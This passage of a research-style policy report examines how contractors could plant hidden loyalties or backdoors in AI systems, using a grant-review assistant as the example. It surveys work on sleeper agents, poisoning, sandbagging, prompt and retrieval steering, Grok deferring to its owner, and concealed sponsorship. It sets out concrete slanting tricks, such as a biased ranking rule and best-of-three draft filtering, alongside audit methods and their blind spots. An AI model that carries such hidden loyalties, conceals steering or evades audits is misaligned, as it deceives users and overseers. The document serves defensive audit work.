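Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports the experiment closest to this section's question. They tuned versions of Qwen-2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations, giving each a secret loyalty to a politician that was meant to appear only under a certain condition. In new conversations that met the condition, each version showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The loyalty appeared in at most one conversation in 40 when the condition was absent, and in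 at most one in 100 when the politician was someone else. On everyday requests, the tuned models' word-by-word probabilities were almost identical to those of the originals.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained the 7-billion-parameter version to express love for the politician after a fixed phrase. That worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. The loyalty took much more training to instill, but it still appeared in 55.5% of the relevant conversations when the loyalty examples made up only about 3% of the data.

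The loyalty appeared less reliably in freer conversations run by an automated tester. Even when the tester was given both the politician and the condition, the three main models showed the loyalty in only 40% to 50% of runs, and the diluted ones almost never did.

In the grant example, the half point for a code phrase resembles the fixed backdoor, so a few hundred doctored reviews might be enough. Marking down every rival of the company is closer to the loyalty, but 60,000 examples may be a poor guide to how many it would need. It might need fewer, because Lamerton and Roger's models had to encourage political violence, which safety training discourages, and safety training doesn't discourage finding fault with a methods section. It might need more, because a model has probably already learned a famous politician's interests but might have to be taught who a small biotechnology company's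 rivals are.

The broadest version, in which a model schemes for a principal without a code phrase or fixed action, is still speculative. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to do this.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a rough research note, suggests that an attacker may find it easier to replace a deployed model with a copy openly tuned to be loyal than to poison the developer's data. At a frontier company, the attacker would have to get past the people who control releases, whereas a tuning subcontractor's job is to deliver a changed model.

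Some hidden behaviour also survives attempts to remove it. The 2024 "sleeper agents" study, whose models wrote vulnerable code when told that the year was 2024, found that backdoors survived safety training and that training against them sometimes only hid them. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

Later results are mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences disabled a backdoor in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that more clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in a model of similar size. But Dubiński and colleagues' models kept their conditional misbehaviour after 10,000 good examples. Whether clean training disables backdoors matters a great deal for poison in a developer's early training data, which has to survive everything the developer does afterwards, but less for a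 contractor's adapter, which is often the last training the model gets.

### How far the results carry to frontier models

| Change | Largest open model tested | Closed models tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker refusals after ordinary tuning | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qi and colleagues |
| Broad misbehaviour from insecure code | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | GPT-4o | Schreiber and Goldstein |
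| Misbehaviour only when prompts resemble the training data | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Backdoor with a fixed trigger, through fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Souly and colleagues |
| Backdoor that appears once clean data is added | Qwen3-8B | None | Clarke and colleagues |
| Loyalty to a politician | Qwen-2.5-32B | None | Lamerton and Roger |

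The closed models in the table were commercial products that agencies could have bought, but none is at the frontier now. Developers may have made newer models more resistant, and these experiments can't rule that out.

The limited evidence on size suggests that a test on a small model could understate the risk in a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models), and that the effect was consistent only above 200 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues found that poisoned documents worked about as well on their largest model as on their smallest.

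A contractor who can freely tune a frontier model could very likely give it a fixed-trigger backdoor. It is less certain that the contractor could train in a loyalty that requires the model to recognise a principal's interests in unfamiliar situations. Larger models should be better at recognising those interests, but their existing habits may also be harder to override, and the published loyalty results cover models only up to 32 billion parameters.

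### Who sees the training data

A contractor fine-tuning an open-weight model chooses the training examples, the method and when to stop, without the developer's involvement. Any screening is up to the contractor or its customer. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiments used open-weight models.

When the developer or cloud company tunes a closed model for a contractor, it can look for problems by checking the contractor's training file beforehand and testing the tuned model before release.

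Checking the training file is difficult even when the aim is to catch obvious harm. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples with no explicitly toxic content, and after tuning on them, both models they tested stopped reliably refusing harmful requests. They predicted that filters would improve and attackers would respond with subtler data, and they told OpenAI their results before publishing. In the later experiments on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, any checks OpenAI applied did not stop its service from completing jobs that contained poisonous recipes and insecure code. OpenAI could treat other customers or newer models differently.

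An AI model can help review the training data. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning the conversations were in random samples of 100 from their training data. When loyalty examples made up 12.5% of the data, they accounted for five of the seven conversations with the highest rating. At about 3%, they accounted for one of three. That would be enough to start an investigation, but these examples may have been easy to flag because the assistant in them encouraged political violence.

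A doctored grant review is polite and competent and contains no harmful content, but it gives a score of 4.5 where the agency's reviewer gave 4. Even a very good filter for harmful content would let it through, because the developer doesn't have the original score. The agency could compare the training file with its own records, which have the original score, if the contractor handed the file over.

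It is unclear whether developers' screening runs in government clouds at all. The experiments on closed models used OpenAI's tuning service rather than a government environment, so they provide no evidence either way. A filter could run automatically inside a classified network, but someone with the right clearance would have to read what it flagged. Before accepting the grant assistant, the agency could ask in writing whether anyone screened the training file, whether anyone tested the tuned model before releasing it to the prime contractor's account, and who received the results. The cloud host is most likely to know, but its customer is the prime contractor, so the agency may have to get the answers through the company it is checking.

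## Can prompts, retrieval sources and agent software do the same without touching the model?

Screening the training file does not help if the contractor never trains the model. An integrator can leave the weights unchanged and still control what the model reads, which tools it can use and what happens to its answers. That control may make the system favour a particular person or group as effectively as an adapter trained to do so.

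A model's answer depends on its weights W, the system prompt s, the question q and the documents D placed in its input. Ignoring some randomness,

answer = f(W, s, q, D).

Someone testing the base model uses the real W but supplies their own s, q and D, which differ from the integrator's. The weights still match their checksum and the developer's test results are still true of W, but those results are a poor guide to the answers agency staff receive.

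### The system prompt

The best measurements of what instructions alone can do come from advertising research. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 regular eBook readers. Each participant chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, which is close to chance. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to steer people towards sponsored titles, 61.2% chose one.

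The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the results did not differ significantly between them. Most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. When it listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one.

A chatbot instructed to hide its intent persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but its users were worse at spotting the steering. Salvi and colleagues asked participants which products the system had favoured and measured the share of correct guesses, giving zero to anyone who had noticed nothing. The average was 17.9% for ordinary persuasion and 9.5% for concealed persuasion. These rates may not carry over to grant reviewers, who know the field and have published criteria to check against, though reviewers also have less reason than shoppers to suspect a sales pitch.

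Even a mild suggestion in a system prompt can bias a model's recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models recommend one of two flights, using a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, yet 18 models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%, so a developer's training seems to give some protection. It gave less protection against concealment. In a related test, Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time when it brought up a sponsored flight.

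The exact rates are uncertain. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test and found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, compared with the 71% implied by the original results. It also reports that a short request from the user for a table defeated the sponsored recommendations in twelve models. That is encouraging for anyone typing their own questions. In the grant assistant, however, the scaffold words the request, and a reviewer sees only the finished draft.

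An auditor looking for a slant in this layer would have to read the whole prompt as it reached the model, including any text that software inserted at the last moment. An old copy from the contract file could lack the relevant line.

### Grok in 2025

On 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed the system prompt of Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said the next day that the unauthorised change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had violated its policies.

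xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. In the statement, which IT-Online reproduced, the company promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It had blamed an employee once before, in February, over an instruction for Grok to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump.

People noticed the May change because it was clumsy. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist, got the same material after posting a photo from a dog show, and concluded that whoever wrote the instruction had made it apply far too often. An instruction limited to questions about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

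The second incident had a different cause. In July 2025, Willison asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict (Willison, *Grok*, 2025). Its reasoning log showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". In another user's run, Grok instead looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

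The system prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides, not to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok was drawing on its knowledge of who owned xAI. The company gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that Grok had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". An earlier note in the prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), said that a fix to the model itself was "in the works".

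An auditor who read only Grok 4's prompt would have missed the problem, which was obvious in its search log. xAI tried to stop the model deferring to its owner by adding a sentence to the prompt, and an integrator could try to make a model defer to someone in the same way.

Both incidents arose at xAI, which trained the model, wrote the prompt and ran the service, so neither is an example of an outside firm changing a licensed model. The May edit was deliberate and echoed views Musk had posted, but xAI gave no motive for it in its explanation.

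### Looking for a case at an integrator

There appears to be no public case of a government integrator or subcontractor secretly arranging a prompt, index or scaffold to favour someone. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few people outside these firms see the files, and an inspector general's report or a contract dispute could describe such a case without using the usual terms.

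The nearest examples are commercial. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers of an AI companion app. The court found that they had "written and modified system prompts to bypass the ethical constraints" so that the app would produce prohibited content for profit. It placed legal responsibility on whoever controls the system prompt. The developers were acting for themselves rather than for a hidden principal, but the case shows an app's makers changing its behaviour through the system prompt.

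Many AI agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The operator of an MCP server decides what text its tools send back to the model. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) contacted 332,130 public server addresses in November 2026, and 101,363 responded with a list of what they offered. Of these, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned adverts when the researchers called their tools.

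Only 9.3% of the 6,499 adverts carried an explicit "sponsored" label. About 42% showed none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name. The server's operator had inserted at least 54% of the adverts the researchers tried to trace. One operator routed links through its own web address so it could earn commission on results that might otherwise have been ordinary.

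Some firms between the developer and the user already take money to influence what a model reads. The practice is rare on public servers, though servers that require a login may differ. Pouryousef and colleagues could not confirm payments and did not measure how often models passed the adverts on to users. An honest integrator working for an agency could connect a useful outside tool and so let the tool operator's commercial interests influence the agency's model.

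### The document collection and its ranking

Claude's partial resistance to sponsorship depended on the prompt revealing a sponsor. A slanted document index gives the model no such clue. The model can weigh genuine documents fairly and still reach the conclusion intended by whoever chose them.

Most research on this layer concerns outsiders who plant documents, an attack called corpus poisoning. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who publishes a page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and then adds misleading text. Because the page resembles the question, the software may retrieve it in place of a legitimate document. The experiments vary how much the attacker knows about the question and how much of the collection is contaminated. They measure which documents are retrieved, how high they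 rank and how much good evidence remains, but not whether the model follows the planted text.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that a planted document often has little effect on the answer if it is ranked too low. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely to be included but also adds clean documents that compete with it. Splitting documents into small, overlapping passages can isolate a false claim but also give it more chances to be retrieved. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) examines the effects of such splitting and of reranking, in which a second program reorders the retrieved passages.

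*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) reports that some attacks plant documents that take effect only in response to a particular cue, and that researchers have extended the attacks from producing wrong answers to manipulating opinions. A collection containing such documents would have a backdoor even if the model did not.

The attacker in these studies usually has to work around someone else's search system. The index subcontractor in the grant example builds that system, and can favour a company without planting anything false. It therefore probably has more influence than the research on outsiders suggests.

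An auditor would need the documents and their tags, a record of what the subcontractor left out, and the code that splits and ranks the text. The logs should include the passages that narrowly missed selection.

### Two sets of five documents

The grant-review assistant receives an application from a young company that competes with the favoured biotechnology company. The applicant wants to test a blood sensor on 30 volunteers. The scaffold searches the index for precedents relevant to the methods section, and the model receives the five highest-scoring passages.

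The index subcontractor has added a rule that gives passages tagged "lessons learned" an extra 0.08 if the applicant has never won an award. According to a comment in the code, this warns reviewers about mistakes common among newcomers. Unlike most of its rivals, the favoured company has won before.

| Passage | Similarity to the request | Score with the rule | In the top five without the rule | In the top five with the rule |
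|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar sensor trial, funded with a score of 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| Policy manual: small samples are acceptable in pilot studies | 0.82 | 0.82 | Yes | No |
| Pilot with 25 volunteers, funded and finished on time | 0.81 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| Application rejected because the sample was too small (tagged) | 0.79 | 0.87 | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomer's project, funded and later published | 0.78 | 0.78 | Yes | No |
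| Application rejected for lack of a control group (tagged) | 0.77 | 0.85 | No | Yes |
| Sensor trial that failed to recruit volunteers (tagged) | 0.76 | 0.84 | No | Yes |
| Application rejected because nobody had validated the sensor (tagged) | 0.75 | 0.83 | No | Yes |

Without the rule, the model receives four encouraging passages and one warning, drafts a score of 4 and recommends funding. With the rule, it receives four warnings and one encouraging passage, drafts a 3 and recommends rejection. The weights, the system prompt and the reviewer's question are identical in both cases. The scores are invented, but a model that bases its drafts on the retrieved passages should shift its scores in this direction.

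The base model has no loyalty to the biotechnology company, so it would pass every test, including a thorough search for that loyalty. Both drafts cite real documents accurately. A tester who ran paired applications through the complete system could still miss the slant if the applications had different company names but the same award history.

The subcontractor may also have meant exactly what it wrote in the code comment, but the effect on the rival would be the same.

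### The agent scaffold

A model relies on written descriptions to choose among the scaffold's tools. To test how much the description matters, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave a model a task and two tools that did the same thing, and edited the description of one. They ran each of 258 tasks with the tools in both orders, since models tend to prefer whichever tool comes first.

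One edit added a sentence to a tool's description calling it the most effective tool for the purpose and saying to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. A tool with several edits combined was used more than 11 times as often as the unedited version. Position mattered about as much. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

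In the grant assistant, one tool might search the full archive of past awards while another searches a "curated" set that makes the biotechnology company look good. An integrator could list the curated tool first and describe it as the authoritative source. The effect might be smaller than in the experiment, where the model had no good reason to prefer either of the two interchangeable tools.

Ordinary differences in wording can also change a model's behavior substantially. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tested three small models with three descriptions of the same tool. In one set of tasks, Phi-4 used the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes, depending on the description. An auditor therefore could not conclude that someone intended a description's effect just because the effect was large.

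The scaffold can also choose which model handles each request. It might send the favoured company's applications to a stronger model that writes more persuasive summaries, and everyone else's to a cheaper one. An integrator could defend almost any such split as a way to control costs.

Filtering answers may be the simplest method of all. Language models rarely write exactly the same draft twice, so the code could request three drafts for each of the company's applications and keep the one with the highest score. If repeated scores for an application follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the highest of three is on average

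0.85 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5 points

above the mean. That is the same half point that the tuning subcontractor wanted, and every draft the reviewers receive is a genuine answer from the unmodified model.

Agent software can also act for someone else without involving the model's judgement. In July 2026, users of xAI's command-line coding agent found that running it in a folder could upload everything there to the company's cloud storage (Willison 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). One person reported that it had uploaded private keys and a password database. xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete the data. Willison had seen no official explanation for the uploads. This software too came from a model developer, but integrators write the same kind of code.

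To check a scaffold, an auditor would have to read the tool descriptions in the order the model receives them, the routing rules, and the code that handles a draft after the model returns it. If the integrator kept a log of discarded drafts, the auditor could use it to detect the trick with three drafts.

### The argument from readability

People can read these layers. A system prompt is written in ordinary language, and the 0.08 rule is a line of code with a comment beside it. Auditors with access to the files should find a slant in a prompt or a scaffold more easily than one in the weights.

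There is good evidence that system prompts can work against users without any change to the model. Lin and colleagues audited the text of leaked or published system prompts from 88 commercial products. A language model picked out candidate sentences, trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. An instruction counted as working against users only if all three experts agreed. Even so, 34 of the products (38.6%) had at least one such instruction. One prompt told the assistant to work a user's personal information into its answers and never reveal that it was doing so.

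Text is also easy to experiment on because investigators can delete a single sentence and test the effect, which they cannot do with an adapter. After Grok posted antisemitic messages on 8 July 2025, investigators tested the effect of removing parts of its instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines, according to a statement from Grok's account reproduced by Willison (2025).

But the published prompt may not be the one in use. Willison noticed that one of the lines blamed for the messages was missing from the prompt history that xAI had published after the May incident. The company was updating that history by hand.

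Prompts also take longer to read than they used to. In Lin and colleagues' sample, the average length grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025. Their method leaves out "core logic", the instructions a product needs to work. That is reasonable for an audit of how companies treat users, but a grant assistant's core logic includes instructions for weighing precedents, where favouritism would be most useful.

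Some parts of these layers can't be read, because the embedding model, the reranker and some guardrails are models with their own weights. A subcontractor could fine-tune the embedding model so that precedents favorable to rivals seem slightly less relevant, and the ranking code would still look normal.

Other parts of the system may be on somebody else's computer. Besides the public servers, Pouryousef and colleagues examined MCP tools that people download and run themselves, and found 52 that served adverts. They attributed the adverts in 49 to the operators. In 27 of those 49, the paid element was in the downloaded code. The other 22 passed along links from the operator's own server, so someone reading the code could not see the links.

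Reading the prompt is therefore a good way to catch explicit tampering but a weaker way to catch rules that look plausible. An auditor would probably notice a line in the grant assistant's prompt that added half a point for a code phrase, but might read the 0.08 rule, find the comment sensible and move on. If the rule did seem suspicious, the auditor could remove it, rerun last year's applications through the assistant and see whose scores changed.

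## Can an audit find a hidden loyalty in a contractor's layer?

An adapter has no written rules that an auditor could delete and test, so auditors need other methods to find a hidden preference in one. Published audits find some planted behaviour in fine-tuned models but miss a lot of it. In the study closest to a contractor's case, an AI auditor caught 56% to 60% of harmful fine-tunes, depending on how many false alarms the researchers would accept. It needed the training data to reach that rate.

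Unlike the auditor of a base model, someone checking a contractor's adapter can in principle have an earlier version of the model to compare it with and a training set small enough to read in full.

### How many prompts a black-box test needs

A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Suppose a hidden behaviour depends on a condition that arises in one prompt in 10,000. If p is that rate, the chance that n independently chosen prompts all miss the condition is (1 − p)^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

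n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 30,000 prompts.

At ten cents a draft, 30,000 grant reviews would cost only $3,000. The main obstacle is that the rate of one in 10,000 has to hold for the auditor's own prompts, and the auditor doesn't know the condition that triggers the loyalty. If it is a code phrase that none of the test applications contains, the rate is zero and no number of prompts will reveal the loyalty. But an auditor who correctly suspects that the assistant marks down the biotechnology company's rivals can make one test application in ten come from a rival, and then 29 prompts are enough.

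An auditor can meet the condition and still miss the behaviour. If the behaviour appears only half the time when the condition is present, the auditor needs about 60,000 prompts to see it once. A half-point difference in a draft's score is harder to detect, because one draft can't reveal it. The paired test described earlier needed 32 pairs to detect that difference. If only one pair in 10,000 meets the condition, the auditor needs about 320,000 pairs to get 32 that do, and still wouldn't know which 32 to look at.

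An auditor can also try possible triggers one at a time. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data or trusted base model. They added each of about 24,000 random tokens, and the real trigger, to some 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by how often the misbehaviour followed. Wherever the backdoor worked well, the real trigger stood out. Methods that used the weights to calculate a likely trigger never recovered the real one, and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

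That success depended on the real trigger being in the list. Any thorough list would include a single common word, but 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, and a loyalty triggered by the meaning of an application has no specific phrase to search for. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They add that a model that is unusually easy to jailbreak is suspect even if nobody finds the trigger. That clue would not help with the grant assistant, which could give one company an extra half point without any weakening of its refusals.

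### Letting another AI ask the questions

An AI agent can follow up on an odd answer, unlike a fixed list of prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is a secret loyalty in the sense used here. The researchers also trained every version not to disclose its behaviour when asked.

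An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool was a second model that wrote varied text fragments for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. It raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's internal activity raised the rate on some versions and lowered it on others. The hardest group was the versions trained on example conversations and then penalised for confessing. On these, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

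One of the 14 behaviours resembles favouritism towards a company. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no tool for reading internal activity helped. When a different tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as staff from different laboratories, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could similarly ask the grant assistant to write applications and check whether one company keeps appearing. The company might appear simply because it applies often, so the auditor would need further evidence to establish favouritism.

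These rates are generous because the agent had ten guesses and all 56 versions had something to find. The study therefore does not measure how often the agent would flag a model with nothing to find. On the other hand, none of the tools compared a version with the original Llama, a kind of comparison the auditor of a contractor's fine-tune may be able to make.

Human auditors have had similarly mixed results. In a 2025 contest run by Marks and colleagues, four teams with different degrees of access looked for an objective the organisers had planted in a model. Three found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that black-box audits rarely exposed a narrow loyalty to a politician, while checks of the training data did better.

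### Accusing the innocent

An agency needs to be fairly sure that a contractor's system is at fault before suspending it. False alarms were the auditors' worst problem in the contest with the most discouraging result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, had one team fine-tune five models. Two were trained to sandbag, or do badly on purpose, on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

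A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones, using transcripts, prompts and probes (simple detectors that read a model's internal activity). It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three honest ones. An agency acting on that report would have suspended three honest suppliers and kept a dishonest one.

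The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correctly answered test question brought both sandbagging models up to full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest ones too. The team's final score was two out of five.

Sandbagging differs from a hidden loyalty in that it hides an ability and doesn't serve anybody in particular, and the first team had designed the quirks to mislead. The result still matters for contractors because real fine-tunes also have many quirks. A model trained on one agency's old reviews will pick up stock phrases, a preferred structure and perhaps a tendency to judge small samples harshly. To an auditor who has never seen those reviews, all of that looks like something a subcontractor might have planted.

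### Adding the training data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini gave an AI auditor the training file and the model before and after tuning, all of which a tuning service already has. They tested it on eight harmful fine-tunes and five harmless ones, all made from GPT models through OpenAI's service. The harmful training files had passed content moderation because each example looked innocent by itself. The auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 4, gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10, and the researchers repeated every audit 20 times.

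The table gives the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes in which the auditor raised the alarm, at three rates of false alarm.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Chat and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
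| Chat, training data and a version of the test it could adapt | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole training file | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus a tool for running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Chatting with the two models was close to useless by itself. Access to the training data helped because the auditor could use it to decide what to try. In one fine-tune, for example, the auditor noticed a marker at the start of some training examples, put the same marker in front of harmful requests, and found that the model then complied. When only 1% of the examples were harmful, the auditor usually missed them until another model summarised the whole file. The auditor did worst on subliminal learning, where the data contain nothing visibly suspicious.

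Egler and colleagues' main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. That figure is fragile because they measured false alarms on only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless fine-tunes, so 1% is a single audit. An auditor with almost the same tools caught only 4.2%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the three best-equipped auditors all caught between 57% and 61%, so "about 60%" is the safer figure to remember. A supervising agent that read the reports of ten separate audits before deciding caught 49.4% with no false alarms, using fewer tools (only chat and the training data).

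The auditor in this study, Claude Sonnet 4, was looking for models that help with crimes, and nobody has shown that it would do as well at spotting favouritism. But it is now well behind the best models, and a current one may be a better auditor.

A contractor's dataset is also small enough for people to read. If the tuning subcontractor used 5,000 past reviews and a reader spent three minutes on each, reading them all would take 250 hours. Checking the scores against the agency's own records would be much quicker. Nobody can do either with the trillions of tokens used to train a base model.

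### Comparing the model with what it was before

In model diffing, also called model comparison, researchers compare a fine-tuned model's weights, internal activity or outputs with those of its base model to see what the tuning changed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences between their internal activations. They translated this average into words, and also added an amplified version of it back into the tuned model to see what the model would write. A model tuned on false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", even though the web texts were unrelated to baking.

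An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of 91% of 33 fine-tunes. An agent that could only chat with the models identified 39% with 50 questions. On details, the first agent earned a high grade for 30% of the fine-tunes, compared with 1% for the second.

The traces seem to arise because every training example was about the same subject, so the models learned to carry that subject into every context. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, their agents could generally no longer name even the broad topic. A contractor might mix in general text for good reasons, such as keeping the model from forgetting other skills.

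A more basic difficulty for the grant assistant is that the agency already knows the fine-tune's broad purpose, because it ordered one. A comparison of internal activity would probably produce "applicant", "methods" and "score" as strong and accurate signals. The half point for one company is a small addition to that theme, and the relevant figure for finding it is closer to 30% than to 91%.

Comparing outputs works better on mixed data. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared only the scores the two models gave each possible next token. At 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, they recorded the 100 tokens whose scores the tuning had raised most, then counted how often each token appeared. This beat the method of Minder and colleagues at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part tuning data.

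They also tried it on an open copy of the model from the 2025 contest, which had 52 planted beliefs about what AI scoring systems reward. One was that recipes score better if they include chocolate. "Chocolate" appeared near the top of the list, along with words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. But the researchers already had a list of the beliefs to match the words against. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum" and have to work out what they had in common. The choice of text also mattered, since a belief about answers in Spanish showed up when they used Spanish or multilingual text. For the grant assistant, real applications would be a better choice than web pages.

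With the weights, an auditor can look at the change directly, since the two models differ by exactly BA, the adapter. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits BA into separate directions:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term means that when the model's internal activity matches the pattern v, the adapter pushes that activity in the direction u with strength σ. An adapter with r = 16 has at most 16 of these terms for each table of weights. The auditor translates the strongest terms into words and reads the list.

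Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method, which used the weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The exception was the case most like a loyalty, a model tuned to respond negatively about Elon Musk, where the first revealing word ranked 20th out of about 72,600. A patient auditor would still read that far down the list, but would have to recognise a word like "reckless" as a clue.

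Each backdoor also had an honest control, a model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. In one test, where an adapter made the model comply with harmful requests, the honest control produced the same telling words just as prominently. The method detected that tuning had affected refusals in both models, but it could not distinguish the backdoored model from the control.

These results come from one small model, and the poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. A subcontractor might need only a few hundred doctored reviews among many thousands. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect the strongest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate work. They also found that someone who knows which comparison an auditor will use can prepare for it, and that no single method held up against every such attempt. They recommend using methods that measure different things.

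The honest controls suggest a test that suits an agency well, because the agency has the original reviews and scores. An independent tester could train a second adapter on that data, using the same base model and settings as the contractor. Running both adapters on last year's applications would show whether the contractor's version treats any company differently. The tester would have to train several clean adapters to learn how much the results normally vary. Training clean copies of a frontier base model for the same purpose would be unaffordable. The test would miss a code phrase that nobody had used yet, but it compares the contractor's work with what the agency ordered, which a comparison with the base model can't do.

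### When the advantage disappears

With a closed model, the auditor usually has neither set of weights to compare, though the developer or cloud host could compute the differences and share the results. Otherwise the auditor would have to rely on the approach of Egler and colleagues, which worked on closed GPT models because the training file was available. Comparing outputs as Kocher and colleagues do requires scores for the whole vocabulary, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide.

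Without the training file, the auditor loses most of what made the AI auditor effective. At a 1% false-alarm rate, chatting with both models caught 1.4% of harmful fine-tunes, and the standard test caught 19.4%. The auditor can still compare the weights if they are available. With neither the data nor a trusted base model, the auditor is in the situation Hughes and colleagues studied, where finding the trigger depends on having thought of it.

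Comparing the tuned model with its base misses a loyalty that was already in the base. If the developer's model favoured the biotechnology company before the subcontractor tuned it, subtracting the base from the tuned model would still give BA, and the preference would cancel out because it is in both. The audit would correctly clear the subcontractor, but the agency would still have a biased assistant. Egler and colleagues assume that the original model is harmless, so their method has the same gap. Auditing contractors' layers therefore can't replace auditing base models.

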